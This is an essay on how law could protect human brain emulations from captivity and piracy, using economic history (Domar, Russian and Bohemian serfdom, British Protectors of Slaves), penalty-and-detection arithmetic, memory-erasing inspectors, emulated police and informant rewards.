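Gizmodo raised the possibility that the law would treat a successful human emulation as a non-entity, which would leave it without standing, the legal right to bring a case. A legislature could grant standing in one sentence, but giving a captive copy a practical way to use it would be much harder.

A human prisoner might shout to a passer-by or smuggle out a letter, but a copy's host controls the copy's messages and can restore it to a state saved before it thought of complaining. Even if the law required every virtual office to have a telephone line to the court, a dishonest host could connect the line to a fake clerk, and the copy might be unable to tell.

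Somebody outside the machine therefore has to start the case. An official could call a registered copy without warning, over a connection that the official's own technicians had checked, but nobody would call a hidden copy.

### Motive

Few human officials will expect to wake up as a captive copy, whereas a judge who hears burglary cases could be burgled. Many voters would also gain from captive labour, through cheaper goods or pensions invested in the firms that use it.

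Chomanski doubts that voters would correct officials who neglected emulations, and is also wary of licensing the people who create emulations. Some philosophers have proposed licensing parents, and critics object that interest groups would capture the body that issued the licences. The same could happen to a body that issued emulation licences if the licences brought money or prestige.

People without a personal stake do sometimes act. British abolitionists campaigned for people they would never meet and whose situation they would never share. But they took decades to succeed. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery in the Caribbean colonies did not begin to end until 1834. During those 27 years, copies running at five times human speed would live through 135 years.

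### What Russian serfdom suggests

Hanson uses economic history to predict when people would be most tempted to enslave copies. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* (Overcoming Bias), he quotes the economist Paul Krugman's argument that enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of keeping him alive. Caplan similarly explains on Econlib (2012) that slaves had a price because their owners kept the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep.

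*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) gives the fullest version of the argument. Where good land is free, a peasant can start a farm, so a landowner must offer at least what the peasant would earn alone, which leaves the landowner almost nothing. Landowners can then live off their estates only if the law stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

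His main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars that it could not pay for from taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected peasants to support them. Conquests along the Volga from 1552 opened up better soil, and many peasants moved there. Landowners competed for those who remained, and over the next hundred years the government turned free peasants into serfs by gradually taking away their right to move.

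The Russian state imposed serfdom because it wanted an army, and a ministry that wanted a million obedient copies would have much the same reason not to enforce people's rights over their own brain scans.

Domar admitted that one major case did not fit his theory. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. He suggested a political explanation: landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted the remaining peasants to be free to move, so landowners never united behind a ban on movement.

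In *Was Domar Right?*, the economic historians Alex Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie later tested the idea within a single society by analysing 11,349 villages of serfs in Bohemia in 1757. They found that lords demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer. Their 2018 paper, *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, reports that in most villages, 10% more land per household went with about 2% to 3.4% more forced labour by people working alone. For people working with animals, the increase was 5% to 10%.

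Labour scarcity can also help workers, if it raises what they could earn elsewhere. In Bohemia it did little for serfs, because the towns were small and restricted the trades that serfs could practise. A hidden copy would be even worse off than a Bohemian serf, because it could not leave and its captor would control the only machine it could run on. High wages elsewhere would make the copy more valuable to its captor without helping it escape.

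### How large a penalty would have to be

In Hanson's example, a copy costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, so a hidden copy yields its captor $90 a year. If investigators have a 1% chance of finding it each year, a fine F removes the profit only if

0.01 × F > $90, which means F > $9,000 for each copy and each year.

Someone with a million hidden copies would gain $90 million a year and face a fine of more than $9 billion. Hardly anyone could pay that, and a fine larger than the offender's fortune deters no more than losing the fortune would. Prison has a similar limit, because a person who risks a life sentence for one captive copy has little more to fear if they make another million. Better detection would therefore deter more than heavier fines. If investigators found 30% of hidden copies each year, a fine of just over $300 per copy would be enough.

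Businesses would be more tempted to pirate emulations than ordinary software because, as Shulman notes, emulated labour would make up a much larger share of their costs than any program does today.

Captive copies may be profitable even if they work badly. Domar explains that an owner gains by replacing a slave with a free worker only if the free worker's extra output is worth more than the extra pay. At a wage of $100, a free copy would have to produce over $90 more than a captive one, so captivity would stay profitable until it cut the copy's output by nine-tenths.

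### Why fees and wage floors make piracy pay

Hanson's warning that a minimum wage would encourage hidden copies applies to any rule that makes a lawful copy more expensive. Suppose hardware costs $10 a year and competition has pushed the rest of a copy's pay down to $2. The table shows this case with either a fee for the source person or a legal minimum wage added.

| Rule | Yearly cost of a lawful copy | Pirate's yearly gain | Fine needed at 1% detection |
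|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or minimum wage | $12 | $2 | $200 |
| $20 fee to the source person | $32 | $22 | $2,200 |
| Minimum wage of $100 | $100 | $90 | $9,000 |

A limit on the number of copies per source person has the same effect if it keeps labour scarce, as empty land did in Russia. This is awkward for supporters of scan rights, because the right is meant to spread income and power through fees and limits.

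Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall almost to the cost of hardware, so that slavery is hardly worth the trouble. A reader of his later post on slavery, also on Overcoming Bias, observed that even a tiny monitoring cost would then wipe out the gain. With the earlier figure of $80,000 a year for hardware, a wage 1% higher leaves a captor $800 per copy. A captor who needed one overseer for every hundred captives would spend

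$80,000 ÷ 100 = $800 per captive

on the overseer's hardware alone.

This might restrain an ordinary employer, but a ruler would still pay extra for guards who can't refuse orders. The remedy also depends on unlimited copying, which lets one family fill a profession or a police force. And it leaves lawful copies too poor to hire a protection agency.

Low wages might not end cruelty either. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias argued that if the threat of pain makes people work harder, copies who accept that threat will win jobs from those who refuse it, even without slavery. Another reader thought that a copy whose host would delete it for not working was already a slave, whatever it earned.

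Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by collecting the source person's fee on hardware. Several European countries put a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films, and pass the money to the copyright holders. If chip sellers collected the $20, a lawful copy would still cost $32, but a pirate would pay $30 and save only $2. But people who use chips for AI would pay the levy too unless they were exempt, and pirates would then claim the exemption. A levy also gives the source person money without giving her a veto.

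### Evidence from children, research subjects and animals

Several institutions already protect those who can't enforce their own rights. Chomanski thinks these institutions have done poorly, and cites that record to argue for competing protectors instead.

On child protection, he says that a number of studies found no effect on children's wellbeing. He cites one, *Is child protective services effective?* (Russell, Kerwin and Halverson, 2018), which used a year of American case records from 2010 and 2011. It compared families with similar levels of risk and found that receiving services had no observable effect on whether maltreatment happened again. This finding is narrower than his claim about wellbeing. The study also counted only maltreatment that a later investigation confirmed, so it would have missed abuse that nobody reported.

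Other researchers are less pessimistic. A review, *Outcomes following child welfare services* (2020), found no robust evidence that contact with these services makes children's lives worse, though this does not prove that the services help. Barth, Berrick and colleagues (2021), in *Research to Consider While Effectively Re-Designing Child Welfare Services*, list ten common misconceptions in the American debate and warn that reforms based on them may harm families. The benefits of child protection are hard to demonstrate, but the evidence does not justify giving up on public protectors. Emulations may still be harder to protect than children, most of whom regularly see a teacher or doctor who might notice a bruise.

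Chomanski's second example is ethics review boards, which approve research on human subjects. He cites one very critical account and several papers that found no workable way to measure how well the boards protect people, so their effectiveness remains an open question. A clearer weakness is that boards review only the studies researchers submit, and nobody would submit a plan to run stolen copies.

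His account of the US Animal Welfare Act is the more useful warning, because the act leaves out farm animals, as well as rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. Some scholars he cites say officials enforce even the remaining rules too weakly. Legislators could similarly pass a strong law for emulations but exempt the most profitable ones. An exemption for copies that run for less than a day could leave out most emulated workers, since Hanson expects most of them to be short-lived copies.

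### The British Protectors of Slaves

The closest historical precedent for an official who defends captive workers comes from the British Empire. In the 1820s the government in London began to reform slavery in some of its colonies without abolishing it. The encyclopedia entry *Protector of Slaves* lists Trinidad, Demerara, Mauritius and Berbice, which is now part of Guyana, among the colonies that had an official with that title.

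The Council of Government of Berbice's *An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction* addressed the Protector's motives by barring him from owning a plantation or the slaves who worked on one, managing an estate, or holding a mortgage on one. If he did any of these things, he automatically lost his post and salary. The wording covered only agricultural slaves, so it seems to have left him free to own household slaves.

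The ban on owning slaves had larger exceptions outside the capital. If the governor could find no other suitable deputy, he could appoint a slave owner and explain the choice to London. The district magistrates served as assistant protectors, and the ban did not at first apply to assistants. An enslaved person on a remote estate might therefore have had to bring a complaint against a slave owner to an official who also owned slaves.

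The ordinance also let the Protector sue on behalf of a slave who claimed freedom or property, but only if he thought the claim was sound. His office was in the town of New Amsterdam, and slaves could not leave their estates without permission, even during their weekly time off. A slave with a complaint therefore had to ask the owner for permission or risk punishment for going without it. Some went anyway, but officials dismissed many of their complaints, and an owner who was at fault might receive only a written warning.

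The same law also protected slave owners. It set the same fine, 600 guilders, for making a slave work on a Sunday and for hiring someone else's slave without the owner's consent. A ban on pirating scans could likewise free stolen copies while protecting a ruler's claim to lawful ones.

Historians' assessments of the reforms are mixed. Burnard (2018), in *A voice for slaves*, argues that the fiscal, an older office in Berbice, gave enslaved women a way to object to treatment they considered unjust. *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* counts better housing, better healthcare and the end of much corporal punishment as improvements. But slaves complained that they now had to work harder and longer. The Protectors could moderate some of what owners did but had no power to end the owners' control.

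### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital minds to inspect private computers. The inspector would have full access to the computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of the visit, like the treaty monitors Shulman described. Its source code could be public, so the computer's owner and the government could both check how it worked.

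An inspector that can read everything on a machine can also read any scan stored there, and whoever has the complete scan can run it. The proposal is safe only because the inspector reports so little information. A yes-or-no report contains one bit and a three-petabyte scan contains 24 quadrillion, so no government could steal a scan through such reports.

But one bit can harm someone. A government that controlled the inspector's instructions could have it look for banned books or plans for a strike, and forgetting the details afterwards would not help the person it reported. The check on power therefore depends on who decides what the inspector looks for. For software that enforces treaties, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less expert side should design it and the more expert side should examine it, which makes a hidden trick less likely. Civil liberties groups could likewise design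 the inspector and let the government test it, if they had the skill to build one that worked.

Publishing the code would also let a captor run the inspector privately and keep rearranging the evidence until the inspector found nothing. To counter this, the inspector could choose some of its tests at random on each visit.

Mistakes would also matter on such a scale. Suppose that one computer in 10,000 holds a captive copy, and that the inspector gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. Out of a million computers, it would correctly report 99 of the 100 that held captives, but it would also report

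999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 innocent owners.

Only about one report in a hundred would be correct. Officials would have to follow up on every report, and they would remember what they saw.

Readers of Overcoming Bias discussed a more ambitious version, a system with access to every computer in the world. Its proposer conceded that it would be a single point of failure. Anyone who took control of it could read every scan at once, which would concentrate power far more than the piracy it was supposed to stop. Inspecting only large data centres would be much less intrusive and would still find the workforces that could threaten a government, though it would miss small groups of hidden copies.

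### Emulated police

Shulman suspects that rules about emulations would be hard to enforce without emulated police. An officer running at a thousand times human speed could finish thirty days of continuous work in

30 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 43 minutes.

At the compressed rate of $40 per hour the officer experiences, the hardware would cost $28,800. An emulated officer could also interview a fast copy without making it wait days for each answer. She would have a personal reason to care about the crime, because somebody could pirate her too.

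But a loyal, tireless police force made of copies is what a would-be ruler needs. The government would hold the officers' scans and probably own their hardware, so if an officer refused an order, it could replace her with an earlier version of herself. This way of enforcing a scan right comes closer than any other to giving the enforcer the power the right is meant to limit.

The force could be small. If one officer could supervise 1,000 copies running at her own speed, a million copies would need 1,000 officers, which would add about 0.1% to the hardware bill. A thousand officers could not run a country, but they could copy themselves into a million within hours if they controlled enough computers. The earlier limit on any one copy family's share of police posts would help, and a separate body should control the officers' hardware and count them. The officers could investigate and report,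 while only human police could make arrests. That would slow enforcement down again, but only at the arrest stage.

### Rewards for people who report hidden copies

Private lawsuits spread enforcement among many people, especially if those who sue can keep part of the damages, as Chomanski suggests. Similarly, under the US False Claims Act, a private person who exposes fraud against the government can sue and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

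A reward like that could greatly improve detection, because the captor's own staff know where the copies are. Suppose that an operation employs 20 people, and that the reward gives each of them a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The fine needed to remove a $90 profit would then fall from $9,000 to about $140. Lawmakers would do better to keep the fine high, because the informant receives a share of it. A quarter of a $9,000 fine on each of 10,000 copies is $22.5 million. Lawmakers should also stop the reward from growing after the informant learns of the crime, or the informant could earn more by waiting another year to report it.

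The source person's heirs and her free copies would have their own reasons to search for pirated copies. If the lawful fee is $20 a year per copy, a million pirated copies cost the family $20 million a year, enough to fund a lot of investigation. Higher fees increase the reward for catching pirates as well as the reward for piracy.

Private suits carry the least risk of creating a new ruler, because they give nobody a general power to search computers. They would work much less well if a captor replaced its human staff with captive copies, who could not go home and call a lawyer. A pirate operating from a friendly foreign country could also ignore a suit.

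Lawsuits, fines and informants would be weakest as checks on the government. Many states limit lawsuits against themselves, and a fine paid by a ministry would move public money from one government account to another. A government informant might go to prison for revealing secrets.

Prison inspections offer a model for inspecting a government's use of emulations. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee can visit places of detention in its 46 member states and speak to prisoners in private. Its members come from many countries, and it cannot release anyone or give orders to guards. A similar committee for emulations could bring its own equipment, talk to copies in government data centres and publish what it learned. It would have no police force or stock of scans for a ruler to capture. A ministry could still refuse it entry, but other governments would know, perhaps before the ministry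 had a million copies running.
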